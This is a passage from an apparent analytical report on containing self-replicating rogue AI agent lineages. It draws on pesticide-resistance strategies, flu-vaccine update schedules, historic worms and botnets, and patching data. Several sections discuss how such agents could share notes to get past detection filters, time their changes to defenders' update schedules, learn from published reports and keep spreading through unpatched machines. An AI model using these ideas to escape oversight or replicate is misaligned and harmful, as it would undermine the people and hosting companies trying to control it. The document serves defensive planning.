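| Mixture against rotation | Better in 14 of 16, worse in 1, depends in 1 | Better in 2 of 8, equal in 5, worse in 1 |
| Mixture against mosaic | Better in 5 of 7, worse in 1, depends in 1 | Better in the only one |
| Rotation against switching after failure | Better in 3 of 7, equal in 4 | Better in 7 of 9, equal in 2 |
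| Rotation against mosaic | Better in 2 of 11, equal in 3, worse in 5, depends in 1 | Better in 2 of 3, worse in 1 |

Mixtures do less well in experiments than in models, perhaps because of how researchers ran the experiments. Nearly all the experiments began with at least one kind of resistance already present in more than one individual in 1,000, which makes it more likely that some individuals can resist the whole mixture. Many also ended before resistance appeared under either a mixture or a rotation, so they could not show which lasts longer.

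Later work has made the case for mixtures less clear. *The effect of linkage disequilibrium on the evolution of resistance to multiple pesticides* (2026) compared rotations and mixtures under 30,000 sets of assumptions. Rotations did better in 74% of them and mixtures in 26%, but this result needs caution, according to the paper, because some of the assumptions do not correspond to anything usable in the field. *Are Efficient-Dose Mixtures a Solution to Reduce Fungicide Load and Delay Evolution of Resistance?* tested mixtures at the lowest doses that still controlled the fungus and found that they were not consistently more durable than single fungicides. Most earlier studies had used each component at its full dose, so that either one alone could kill the target. Defenders who combined several weak filters to avoid blocking legitimate customers might likewise lose much of the protection.

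In simulations of the weed Johnsongrass, *Theoretical assessment of persistence and adaptation in weeds with complex life cycles* found that alternating two herbicides did not lower the risk of resistance compared with using one. It cites another simulation in which alternating two herbicides delayed resistance only if resistance had a fitness cost, which makes resistance to one herbicide decline while farmers are using the other. AI agents that kept notes on every filter they had met would not lose their resistance to one filter while defenders used another. A weekly rotation would also give a lineage with a 54-minute generation about 187 generations to adapt to each filter before the next one replaced it.

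A mosaic, with a different filter at each hosting company, would work against agents that inherited only from their parent. An agent that got past one company's filter would send copies to a second company, where the filter would remove most of them. But if agents shared notes, the mosaic would divide a hard problem into several easy ones, because the agents at each company could find a way past the local filter and pass it on to the rest.

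Defenders who wait for a new variant and then build a filter for it are switching after failure, which did not beat a mixture or a rotation in any of the comparisons. Of the four strategies, a mixture of independent, full-strength filters is the best supported for use against agents, because it does not depend on resistance having drawbacks for agents and it makes them face all the filters at once.

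Mixtures are also expensive. If each of three filters wrongly flags 1% of legitimate customers, and one flag is enough to shut down an account, nearly 3% of legitimate customers lose their accounts. The REX Consortium describes the same difficulty in farming and medicine as a tragedy of the commons, in which each user gains in the short term by skipping the extra effort, but the resulting resistance harms everyone. A hosting company would similarly bear the whole cost of running three filters and losing customers, while much of the benefit would go to its competitors.

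## What does the yearly flu vaccine show about updating on a fixed schedule?

Most human vaccines have kept working for decades without changes, but flu viruses evolve so quickly that their vaccine needs regular updates. Laboratories around the world collect flu viruses from patients all year. Experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) meet each February to recommend strains for the northern hemisphere's next vaccine, and each September for the southern hemisphere's. Regulators and companies use these recommendations to develop, produce and license the vaccines (WHO, 2026).

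For the 2026–27 northern season, WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026) named the strains on 27 February. The European Medicines Agency's *EU recommendations for the seasonal influenza vaccine composition for the season 2026/2027* (2026) followed on 26 March. Vaccination starts around September, about seven months after WHO chose the strains, and the virus keeps changing in the meantime.

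### Measuring drift

Antibodies against hemagglutinin, a protein on the surface of flu viruses, protect people from infection. Mutations change this protein, a process called antigenic drift, so antibodies against older viruses attach less well to newer ones.

Flu viruses make red blood cells clump together unless antibodies stop them, and researchers usually use this to measure drift. They infect a ferret with one strain, take serum (the liquid part of its blood, which contains the antibodies) and see how far they can dilute it before it no longer prevents another strain from clumping the cells. Each twofold difference in dilution counts as one antigenic unit. If the serum still works against its own strain at 1/1,280 strength but must be at 1/160 strength to work against a newer one, the two strains are three units apart.

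*Mapping the Antigenic and Genetic Evolution of Influenza Virus* (Smith et al., 2004) used 4,215 such measurements to map 273 H3N2 viruses collected between 1968 and 2003. The viruses formed 11 clusters, mostly in order of date, and the centres of consecutive clusters were 4.5 units apart on average. In two of the ten transitions, a single amino acid change consistently separated the new cluster from the old one. At the time, health authorities updated the vaccine when they expected a gap of at least two units between it and the next season's viruses.

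In *Integrating influenza antigenic dynamics with molecular evolution* (2014), Bedford, Suchard and colleagues found that H3N2 drifts by an average of 1.01 antigenic units a year. The other three kinds of flu they studied drift more slowly, at 0.62 units for H1N1 and 0.42 and 0.32 for the two lineages of influenza B.

### How old is the match?

Let L be the lead time, from choosing a strain to using the vaccine, and let C be the time between updates. On the day a vaccine comes into use, the choice behind it is already L months old. Just before the next vaccine replaces it, the choice is L + C months old. If the age rises steadily between those two values, the average is

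L + C/2

With a seven-month lead and a 12-month cycle, the age runs from 7 to 19 months and averages 13. The table shows how a shorter lead or cycle would change this, and how far H3N2 would drift at Bedford and colleagues' average rate.

| Schedule | Lead | Cycle | Average age of the match | Average H3N2 drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present schedule | 7 months | 12 months | 13 months | 1.1 units |
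| Update twice as often | 7 months | 6 months | 10 months | 0.8 units |
| Halve the lead | 3.5 months | 12 months | 9.5 months | 0.8 units |
| Do both | 3.5 months | 6 months | 6.5 months | 0.5 units |

Halving the lead time (L) saves L/2 and halving the cycle length (C) saves C/4, so halving the lead time saves more whenever it is longer than half the cycle.

For flu, the advantage of a shorter lead is larger than the table suggests, because infections are concentrated in winter. US flu activity usually peaks between December and February, 10 to 12 months after the vaccine's strains are chosen. A shorter lead would improve the match throughout the winter, while an extra update in March would come too late for most of that season's infections.

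Drift is also more uneven than its average rate suggests. Ten transitions between clusters in 34 years is an average of one every 41 months. If they came at regular intervals and each new cluster took over at once, a vaccine with an average age of 13 months would belong to the wrong cluster about a third of the time. At 9.5 months, the figure would be a little under a quarter.

The same formula gives the average wait between the appearance of a new variant and a vaccine that matches it, if variants appear at random times. For example, CDC first identified subclade K, a drifted branch of H3N2, in June 2025, four months after the strain choice for the 2025–26 winter. The next choice for the northern hemisphere was eight months away and production would take another seven, so the model predicts a wait of 15 months. WHO recommended a subclade K virus in February 2026, for vaccines that people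 would start to receive around September.

WHO also met in between. Its *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2025), issued that September for the southern hemisphere, changed the H3N2 component but still used a virus from 2024. Experts may need more than the first sighting of a variant before they choose it for the vaccine.

At other times, an update changes nothing. WHO's September 2026 recommendations named the same three strains as its February ones, according to CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots*. *Les experts consultatifs de la FDA américaine recommandent les souches du vaccin*, by S K and Mahatole, quotes the epidemiologist Arnold Monto as saying that US advisers found the decision easy because little had changed.

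### How well does an outdated vaccine work?

Researchers estimate a flu vaccine's effectiveness by comparing vaccination among patients who sought care for similar symptoms and tested positive or negative for flu. In CDC figures for the largest US network in 2025–26, 4,943 of 21,801 outpatients with flu had received the vaccine, or odds of 0.29. Among patients who tested negative, 27,338 of 86,738 had received it, or odds of 0.46. The ratio of these odds is 0.64, so the vaccine reduced the odds of a flu visit by 36%. Adjusting for differences such as age and region leaves the result at 36%.

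The table gives the last 11 estimates from CDC's *Past Seasons' Vaccine Effectiveness Estimates*. There is none for 2020–21, when very little flu circulated.

| Season | Effectiveness | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 19% | 10 to 27 |
| 2015–16 | 48% | 41 to 55 |
| 2016–17 | 40% | 32 to 46 |
| 2017–18 | 38% | 31 to 43 |
| 2018–19 | 29% | 21 to 35 |
| 2019–20 | 39% | 32 to 44 |
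| 2021–22 | 36% | 21 to 48 |
| 2022–23 | 30% | −9 to 54 |
| 2023–24 | 44% | 36 to 51 |
| 2024–25 (preliminary) | 56% | 54 to 58 |
| 2025–26 (preliminary) | 36% | 33 to 39 |

Maloney, Reeves and colleagues, in *Interim Estimates of 2025–26 Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness*, report that H3N2 dominated the season and that subclade K accounted for 93% of the genetically characterised H3N2 viruses. Vaccine effectiveness was 20 percentage points lower than the year before, but close to the 11-season median of 38%. In 2018–19, when another drifted H3N2 virus circulated, effectiveness was 29%, about ten points lower than in the seasons before and after.

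Results from other countries also varied. *Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness in England in autumn 2025* reported 72–75% protection against emergency visits and hospital admissions in children and 32–39% in adults, soon after vaccination. *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance* reported 25–45% protection across all ages in Europe, similar to other seasons. *Modest protection from vaccination against influenza A(H3N2) subclade K, Beijing, China* reported 23.5%.

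Protection against H3N2 alone is less certain. One US network estimated it at 35% against outpatient visits by children. A smaller network estimated 11% for adults, with a confidence interval from −18% to 33%, so the vaccine may not have protected that group against H3N2 at all.

A mismatched vaccine can still protect people because antibodies lose their effect gradually as the virus changes. Against a strain two units away, serum has to be four times as concentrated to work as well, and some people have enough antibodies to make up the difference. The vaccine also has three components, and in 2025–26 the H1N1 component still matched the circulating H1N1 viruses.

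Ferret tests may also exaggerate the loss of protection in people. The serum normally comes from a ferret infected with a single strain, whereas most adults have been exposed to many flu viruses, and a vaccine can strengthen antibodies they already have. English researchers found that ferret serum reacted poorly with subclade K, but the vaccine's effectiveness stayed within its usual range. *Strain Matching of Seasonal Influenza Vaccines and Emergence of Neuraminidase Inhibitor Resistance*, which covers ten years of data from China, concludes that a good match matters but does not fully determine protection.

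Even weak protection prevents many illnesses when enough people have it. The CDC estimates that vaccination prevented 71,000 US hospitalisations and 4,300 deaths in 2022–23, when the vaccine was only 30% effective.

### Producing the vaccine faster

Manufacturers make most conventional flu vaccines using eggs. An mRNA vaccine instead contains genetic instructions that people's own cells use to make the viral protein, which should make updates faster. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first one for flu, Moderna's mFLUSIVA, on 5 August 2026 for adults aged 50 and over. *FDA approves first mRNA-based flu vaccine* (Haulund, Dillinger and Tirrell, 2026) reports that the new vaccine needs less time between strain choice and use, which could bring a closer match to the strains in circulation.

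In a trial with 40,805 adults in 11 countries, people who received the mRNA vaccine had a 26.6% lower risk of confirmed flu-like illness than those who received a standard vaccine. ConsumerAffairs' *FDA approves first mRNA flu vaccine for adults 50 and older* reports that the FDA is still uncertain how the vaccine will perform in different seasons. The trial's main analysis covered a single season and compared two whole products, so it does not show how much choosing the strains later would add to protection.

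Faster production shortens the lead time only if the strains are also chosen later. WHO's February 2026 recommendations covered mRNA vaccines like all the others, so a company that followed them would use strains chosen just as early. Buyers also plan far ahead. According to KSL's *US FDA approves first mRNA flu shot from Moderna*, Moderna missed the contracting cycle for the 2026 US season, and analysts expect little revenue from the vaccine before the second half of 2027.

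With a three-month lead time, experts could have chosen the strains for the autumn 2025 vaccine in June, when CDC identified subclade K. They would still have had to guess that the newly found variant would dominate the winter.

### Forecasting the winner

Forecasts are meant to help health officials choose vaccine strains that match the viruses that will be circulating when people get vaccinated. If forecasts were reliable *h* months ahead, the match would effectively be *h* months less out of date, without any change to production or the schedule.

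In *A predictive fitness model for influenza* (2014), Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig proposed a model that predicts an H3N2 strain's share a year later from its present share and its estimated fitness, much as the filter example at the start did for variants A and B. The model raises the fitness estimate for changes at the sites where antibodies attach and lowers it for mutations elsewhere in hemagglutinin, which tend to be harmful.

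Later results are mixed. Huddleston and colleagues (2020) found that adding laboratory measurements of drift improved forecasts based on genetic sequences alone. But Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues (2021) found that the best predictor of whether a mutation would take over was how common it already was. Whether it lay at a known antibody site had little predictive value.

Such forecasts also rank only known strains. Nobody had identified subclade K in February 2025, so even a perfect ranking would not have included it.

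### Aiming at parts that change little

A broader vaccine could use older strains and still protect people as well. If it worked equally well against viruses twice as many units away, it would do about as well on the present schedule as today's vaccine would with strains half as old on average.

Researchers have tried to get this breadth by targeting parts of the virus that change slowly. In an early trial published in 2021, Nachbagauer and colleagues tested vaccines that target the stalk of hemagglutinin, which changes less than its head. The vaccines produced broad, lasting antibodies, but the trial was too small to show whether they prevent flu. Another vaccine, M-001, combined several slowly changing pieces of flu proteins. In 2020, its developer, BiondVax, announced that the vaccine had failed to reduce flu illness in a trial with more than 12,000 people.

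### Detection rules on a calendar

Suppose a hosting company updates its rules for detecting rogue agents every seven days, and each update takes three days to build and test. On average, the rules in use would be based on how the agents behaved 6.5 days earlier. In that time, a lineage with a three-day generation goes through about two generations, and one with a 54-minute generation goes through 173. Daily updates would cut the average delay to 3.5 days, or 93 generations of the faster lineage. No schedule could cut it below 80 generations, because building and testing would still take three days.

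Unlike flu viruses, which do not time their mutations to WHO's meetings, agents might learn when a company finalises its rules and change their behaviour just afterwards. The company would then need the full ten days to respond every time, instead of 6.5 on average. Irregular update dates would make this timing harder. Starting work on an update as soon as a new variant appears would remove the wait for the next date, leaving only the three-day lead.

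Forecasting how rogue AI lineages will change would probably be harder than forecasting flu. Flu researchers have records going back to 1968, and Bedford and colleagues describe H3N2's family tree as a single trunk whose side branches last only one to five years. There are no comparable records for rogue agents, and several lineages could spread at once. But defenders can run the same open-weight models themselves and see which changes get past a draft rule.

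How many variants a detection rule catches depends on what it looks for. A rule that looks for unusually heavy GPU use might still catch agents whose altered files get past a block on known files, but it is also likely to wrongly flag more legitimate customers.

Partial protection is enough to shrink a lineage's population if it keeps the net reproduction number, R, below 1. Suppose a lineage has an R of 1.3 without any filter, and defenders install one on half the machines it tries to reach. If the filter stops 56% of copying attempts on those machines, matching the flu vaccine's effectiveness in its best recent season, R falls to 0.94 and the population shrinks. If the filter is out of date and stops only 36%, R is 1.07 and the population grows. Installing the outdated filter on every machine would lower R to 0.83.

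## How fast has malware changed in response to defenders?

People who write malware can read what defenders announce and respond to it. Conficker, a worm that spread to millions of Windows computers from November 2008, went through five versions in four and a half months, or about one new version every 34 days. Several versions countered something defenders had just done. Other malware changed much less, sometimes because it had finished spreading before anyone could react.

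### Too fast for a response

The Code Red worm attacked Microsoft's web-server software. Microsoft released a patch on 26 June 2001, and the worm appeared on 12 July. A coding mistake made every copy try the same addresses in the same order, so the worm spread slowly at first, mostly reaching machines that were already infected or immune. A second version appeared on 19 July, identical except that each copy chose its own random addresses. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002) found that this version infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours.

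That outbreak ended because the worm was programmed to stop spreading on the 20th of each month, not because defenders stopped it. On 1 August it started again and reached about 275,000 addresses by midnight. Moore and colleagues tested a random 10,000 of the July victims every day to track patching. In the last week of July, the number of patched machines rose by only about 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage. After the worm returned, the patched share rose from 32% to 64%.

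*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that in January 2003 the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red. The worm reached over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000 in all, although a patch had been available for about six months. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, which was easy because few important services used the same network port. The blocks relieved congestion, but the worm had already infected almost every machine it could.

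Growing from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings. This would take ten hours at Code Red's speed and just over two minutes at Slammer's, though Slammer took longer in practice because its own traffic clogged the network. At 54 minutes per copy, the speed in Palisade's test, the same growth would take about 15 hours, even if every attempt succeeded. An AI lineage that has to move gigabytes of weights is unlikely to match Slammer, which fitted into a single 404-byte packet.

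Neither worm had to get past a new defence to spread, because so many machines lacked the existing patch. Code Red's one important change fixed its authors' own mistake.

### Conficker's five versions

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft released a patch for the weakness that the Conficker worm began using 29 days later. The following January, the security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch.

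Each day, infected computers generated a list of 250 domain names and checked them for new instructions. The malware's author could send an update by registering any one of the names. Researchers worked out how to predict the list, and by late January 2009 they were registering the names first.

According to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), researchers, police and domain registries met on 3 February to organise this work. Nine days later, Microsoft announced the partnership, later named the Conficker Working Group, and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of Conficker's author.

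The table combines the history in The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) with the publication dates in the *Conficker Diary* (2009) by SRI, a research institute that analysed the worm.

| Version | Detected | Days since the last version | Main change | SRI's analysis published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | | | 4 February 2009 |
| B | 29 December 2008 | 38 | More ways to spread, including USB drives | 4 February 2009 |
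| B++ | 16 February 2009 | 49 | Could receive updates without the listed domains | 18 February 2009 |
| C | 4 March 2009 | 16 | 50,000 possible domains a day; copies could update each other | 8 March 2009 |
| E | 7 April 2009 | 34 | Installed a spam program and fake antivirus software | |

Some of these dates are uncertain by several days. The Rendon Group gives both 16 and 20 February for B++, but SRI had published its analysis by the 18th. C may have appeared in late February. Researchers also used different letters for the same versions.

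Defenders also got faster. SRI published its analysis of Conficker B 37 days after that version appeared, but took only two days for B++ and four for C, which were relatives of a program it already knew. Publishing an analysis is only part of the countermeasure cycle, though. Researchers had no reliable way to recognise C on a network until about 30 March, 26 days after it appeared.

The new domain list also made much more work for the defenders than for the author. The daily list grew 200-fold, and the number of domain endings rose from eight to 110, including those of many countries. The defenders had less than three weeks to get the registries' cooperation before the new list came into use on 1 April, and they had that time only because the author had written the start date into the code, where researchers could read it. Piscitello notes that some registries would not block names without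 a court order, and that even a one-day delay could undermine the response.

Even if defenders had blocked nearly all the names, the author could still have updated some infected computers. Each computer with version C tried 500 of the 50,000 names a day, so it had a 1% daily chance of trying any particular one. If the author had controlled one unblocked name each day, about 10,000 of every million infected computers would have found it on the first day, and they could have passed the update to others.

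Defenders can also run out of money. In late 2008, the security firm FireEye used the same method against Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam. FireEye locked out the botnet's operators for about two weeks, but they regained control after it could no longer afford to continue.

### How Conficker ended

The Working Group mostly kept Conficker's author from controlling the botnet. Version C still reached nearly a million computers that had run A or B, and version E installed other criminals' software on some of them. E removed itself on 3 May, leaving C behind, and no major new version followed.

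The defenders had much less success in cleaning the infected computers. Piscitello cites an estimate of seven million in October 2009. *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* (Chapman, 2011) reported more than five million in January 2011. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reported that nearly a million remained six years after defenders took over the domains, although the attackers had abandoned the botnet. If these counts are comparable, the number of infected computers halved only about every two years. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) reports that companies still discover infections of this kind when they install network monitoring in old industrial systems.

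Counts of infected computers based on internet addresses are rough, because a computer's address can change. Over two weeks in August 2001, two million addresses appeared to be infected with the Code Red worm, but no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period.

The most sophisticated version, C, did not become the most common. Between April and December 2009, it fell from over a million addresses to between 300,000 and 400,000, while the combined total for A and B levelled off in the millions. C's main improvements helped the author stay in contact with infected computers rather than helping the worm leave more copies. Like a breeder, the author selected for his or her own goals, and the version that best served them was not the fittest in evolutionary terms.

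The Conficker worm could not change without its author, so its design stayed the same once defenders blocked its updates, even though millions of copies survived. If every agent in a rogue AI lineage could rewrite its own instructions, each surviving branch could keep adapting even after defenders blocked the lineage's communications.

### Emotet's return

Emotet appeared in 2014 as malware for stealing bank details and grew into a botnet whose operators sold access to other criminals. It infected more than 1.6 million devices, according to Black Lotus Labs' *What Global Network Visibility Reveals about the Resurgence of One of the* (2022). In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over its network of several hundred servers (Eurojust, *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*, 2021) and redirected the infected machines to police-controlled servers.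 HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021) reports that German police used this access on 25 April to uninstall Emotet from infected devices.

The removal of Emotet did not depend on recognising particular files, so a copy with unusual code had no obvious advantage. Yet Emotet returned on 14 November 2021, 291 days after the police announced the takedown. That evening, researchers saw computers infected with TrickBot, a separate botnet, trying to download new Emotet code (cyber.wtf, *tl;dr*, 2021). Emotet's malicious emails resumed the next day (Duncan, *Emotet Returns*, 2021). By March 2022, Black Lotus Labs had counted about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries, or 8% of the earlier total.

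People restored Emotet from outside, using another botnet that still had access to victims, so in biological terms its return was immigration rather than evolutionary rescue. The 291 days are also a poor measure of how quickly Emotet's operators could have changed its code, because the operators may have spent much of that time avoiding the police or rebuilding their business.

A rogue AI lineage could return in the same way if someone had kept its files. Removing every running copy would stop it from adapting on its own, but a person could later restart it with a newer model. Defenders who had dismantled their monitoring by then would have to rebuild it.

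### Families and replacements

Publishing malware's source code lets many people change it at the same time. Mirai's author published the code for that botnet, made up largely of cameras and home routers, in 2016, and other criminals have since built many botnets from it. One of them is Aisuru, which is closely related to Kimwolf, the botnet Anthropic used as a yardstick. Locking out one author, as the Working Group did with Conficker, cannot stop a family like this from changing. A published scaffold for a self-copying agent would create the same problem, and the agents might modify it too.

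Even when a takedown succeeds, a competitor may take over the business. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports that after authorities and companies disrupted Lumma, a program that steals passwords and other data, a rival called Vidar filled the gap. This resembles competitive release in drug treatment, except that Vidar did not need to resist anything, because the takedown targeted a different program.

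Other botnets have persisted or reappeared after disruption. SC Media's *More than 10,000 IPs hijacked by SystemBC botnet* reports that SystemBC was still active on more than 10,000 IP addresses after a 2024 police operation against it. German authorities seized the control servers of BADBOX, a botnet of consumer devices, in December 2024, and researchers described a successor, BADBOX 2.0, the following March. NCSC Ireland reports that defenders have since redirected traffic from nearly three million BADBOX 2.0 devices. The successor may have existed before the seizure, so the three-month gap doesn't show how quickly the attackers responded.

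At least one trend favours defenders. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) counted 14,952 botnet control servers in the first half of 2026, 30% fewer than in the previous six months. But takedowns have to continue, partly because there are still so many servers. In November 2026, police seized 235 in an operation that Shadowserver's *News & Insights* (2026) describes. Spamhaus found that many about every three days, on average, in the first half of 2026.

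### New files with old behaviour

Counting new malware files would greatly exaggerate how quickly malware adapts. Eurojust notes that many botnets like Emotet change their code each time they run, which makes the files harder for antivirus programs to recognise. If 10,000 infected machines each have a different file but the files all behave identically, a list of known files needs 10,000 entries, while a detector that looks for the behaviour needs only one rule.

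What changed in a malware variant is a better guide to its importance than how much of the code changed. SRI estimated that Conficker B++ shared 86% of its code with B, but the new part gave the author a way around the domain blocks. Code Red's second version changed far less of the code and had a much larger effect.

Language models can already produce such changes while malware is running. In November 2025, Google described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code. One version did this every hour, about 800 times as often as Conficker's author released a new version. But the rewriting was meant to disguise the program, not to give it new abilities, and Google judged that it could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. The program also depended on access to Gemini, which Google could cut off.

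### Which part of the work could AI speed up?

Human authors made the important changes to Code Red, Conficker and Emotet, so these cases show how quickly people redesign malware when they have a reason to, not how quickly it evolves by natural selection. An author can replace a design in one step and send it to existing copies, without waiting for a better variant to outcompete the others. Conficker C first reached many of its machines as an update to existing copies.

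People also stop for reasons other than technical difficulty. Some researchers thought that publicity had scared Conficker's author away from doing more. Bitsight's *Emotet Botnet Rises Again* reports that Emotet sometimes stopped sending emails, usually while its operators were working on an update. The average of 34 days between Conficker versions is therefore one author's pace under pressure. Other people might work faster, and the average can't be used to predict the pace of AI agents.

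In 34 days, a lineage with a 54-minute generation would go through about 900 generations, while one with a three-day generation would go through 11. The extra generations would help the faster lineage only if they brought useful changes, since one competent programmer would improve the malware more than 900 generations of exact copying.

AI agents could probably save the most time in writing and testing changes, because hundreds of them could run tests at once. The agents might also catch mistakes like the one that held back Code Red's first version for a week. Delivery could also be faster, because a capable agent could change itself, whereas Conficker's author had trouble reaching copies that were already running. The University of Toronto's laboratory worm partly does this by working out a new attack for each machine.

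Learning what defenders have done may be harder to speed up. A deleted agent cannot report what gave it away, and the survivors may know only that other agents have stopped responding. Conficker's author could learn a great deal from public sources. Version B used an encryption method that researchers had published only ten weeks earlier, and B++ appeared four days after Microsoft announced the partnership, although the blocking had begun at least 19 days before. Agents with internet access could read the same sources within minutes. SRI's rapid reports helped other defenders, but surviving agents could also use similar reports about a rogue AI lineage to learn how the others were caught.

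## How long do detection, patching and takedown take?

In 2025, half of the intrusions that the security firm Mandiant investigated went unnoticed for two weeks or more. Organisations in Verizon's annual breach report took a median of 43 days to fully patch a vulnerability. In 43 days, a lineage that produced a new generation every 54 minutes would go through about 1,150 generations, and one that took three days per generation would go through 14.

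Nobody has yet had to remove a rogue AI lineage, so most of the available data on response times come from defending against human attackers. Each figure covers only part of the process of detection, patching and takedown, and some parts are much better measured than others.

### Noticing an intruder

Security firms call the time between a break-in and its discovery the dwell time. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The increase came largely from espionage and from North Koreans working in IT jobs under false identities. Both kinds of case had a median of 122 days. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a malicious program that runs on network equipment where ordinary detection software does not work, went undetected for 393 days on average.

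The median hides such cases. If every intrusion in the slower half had lasted ten years, it would still be 14 days.

Mandiant's figures cover targeted attacks that it investigated, so they leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered. Attackers who announce themselves also shorten the median dwell time. Victims learned of the break-in from the attacker in 14% of all cases and 44% of ransomware cases. A rogue agent would have no reason to announce itself, but one that copies tens of gigabytes of weights and keeps a GPU busy may be easier to notice than a spy.

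Defenders do not have to find every copy to learn that a lineage exists. Suppose each copy has the same constant risk of discovery, with a median of D days, and the population doubles every T days. There is an even chance that somebody has found at least one copy by the time the population reaches

1 + 0.69 × D/T

With a D of 14 days, defenders would first discover a lineage that doubles every 54 minutes after about seven hours, when it had about 260 copies. They would first discover one that doubles every three days after about six days, when it had about four. Both discoveries come much sooner than the median dwell time suggests, especially for the faster lineage, but defenders would then have to find roughly 259 other copies of it. The calculation is optimistic for defenders because whoever finds the first copy may mistake it for an ordinary intrusion.

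### Working out what happened

The speed of diagnosis depends partly on what records exist. Mandiant notes that organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days. After an intrusion lasting 393 days, they may have no record of how the attacker got in and so not know which weakness to fix.

Diagnosis also requires people, and AI may be adding to their workload. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that AI-generated reports of software flaws are arriving faster than human reviewers can sort them. It says the backlog has forced some bug-reporting programmes to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

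Meanwhile, attackers have cut some of their delays almost to zero. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to a second group. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between break-in and handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's software during the original break-in. Defenders who leave a minor alert until the next morning may by then face a different and more dangerous intruder.

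### Waiting for a patch

Kutscher estimates that attackers now start using a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch is released. Abbasi (2026), in *Threat Research Report*, reports a similar pattern for the most serious flaws that attackers used over four years. Attackers were using half of them before a patch existed, and manual patching was slower than the attackers in 88% of cases.

These figures describe a small minority of flaws. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) counts 48,172 flaws disclosed in 2025, and attackers were using 357 of them (0.74%) in remote attacks with working code. The average of minus seven days therefore shows how late patches arrived for flaws that attackers had chosen, not how quickly attackers could exploit a typical flaw. A few flaws that attackers used for months before patches arrived could also lower the average considerably.

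AI may be shortening these times, but the evidence so far is weak. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says AI has cut the time to exploit known flaws from months to hours. Verizon's data end in October 2025, however, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that this was before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. It attributes the rise in attacks through software flaws mainly to slow patching.

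### Testing and installing it

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports Verizon's results for more than 13,000 organisations. These organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43, and the median number of catalogued flaws that an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16.

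Qualys, which sells software for finding and fixing flaws, gave Verizon more than a billion patching records, counting each flaw on each machine separately. The table shows the share still unpatched at various times after CISA listed the flaw. Each reporting year runs from November to October.

| Days after listing | Year to October 2024 | Year to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% |
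| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Qualys also gives a median of only nine days in both years from detecting a flaw on a machine to closing the case, even though the table shows patching getting worse. The median leaves out cases that organisations never closed. The number of cases grew by 78%, and organisations patched some machines as quickly as before but left more of the others unpatched.

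Patching the last few per cent is very slow. Between days 280 and 364, the unpatched share fell only from 9.7% to 9.0%. At that pace, the remaining 47 million cases would take about three years to clear.

The unpatched share limits how many copies an agent can make. Suppose an agent finds machines at random, depends on one flaw and leaves an average of five copies when every machine has that flaw. Its net reproduction number, R, starts at 5 and falls below 1 only when fewer than 20% of the machines are still unpatched. At the pace in the last column, that takes slightly more than three months. An agent with a starting R of 10 could keep spreading until the share fell below 10%, which takes between six months and a year.

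According to Qualys, between 58% and 63% of cases were still open a week after detection in each of the four years of data. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) repeats Verizon's suggestion that this may be a "speed of light", or upper limit, for patching that depends on human approval. Qualys attributes the limit to testing, scheduled maintenance windows and the need to install patches in a certain order, but the data don't show how much delay each one causes. The comparison with the speed of light is also too strong, because organisations patched 12% of cases before CISA had listed the flaw. Qualys also has a commercial interest in showing that manual patching cannot keep up.

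Owners of cheap TV boxes generally lack the flaw-scanning software that organisations in this sample have, so their devices probably receive patches much more slowly, and some may never receive one.

Many break-ins do not need a software flaw. An AI agent can use weak passwords and badly set permissions, which a patch cannot correct. Help Net Security reports that, among companies' outside suppliers, half of these mistakes took close to eight months to fix.

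A directive that CISA (2026) issued on 10 June requires US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws much faster and leave less urgent ones for later. CyberScoop reports that agencies must fix a flaw within three days if it meets all four of the directive's risk criteria, and must also check whether anyone has already exploited it. According to Automox, a patching company, the previous rules allowed 15 days for flaws in internet-facing systems and about two weeks for flaws in CISA's catalogue. Agencies have 180 days, until about 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines. The three-day deadline is a target for one government's agencies, and it is not yet known how many will meet it.

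### Removing what is already running

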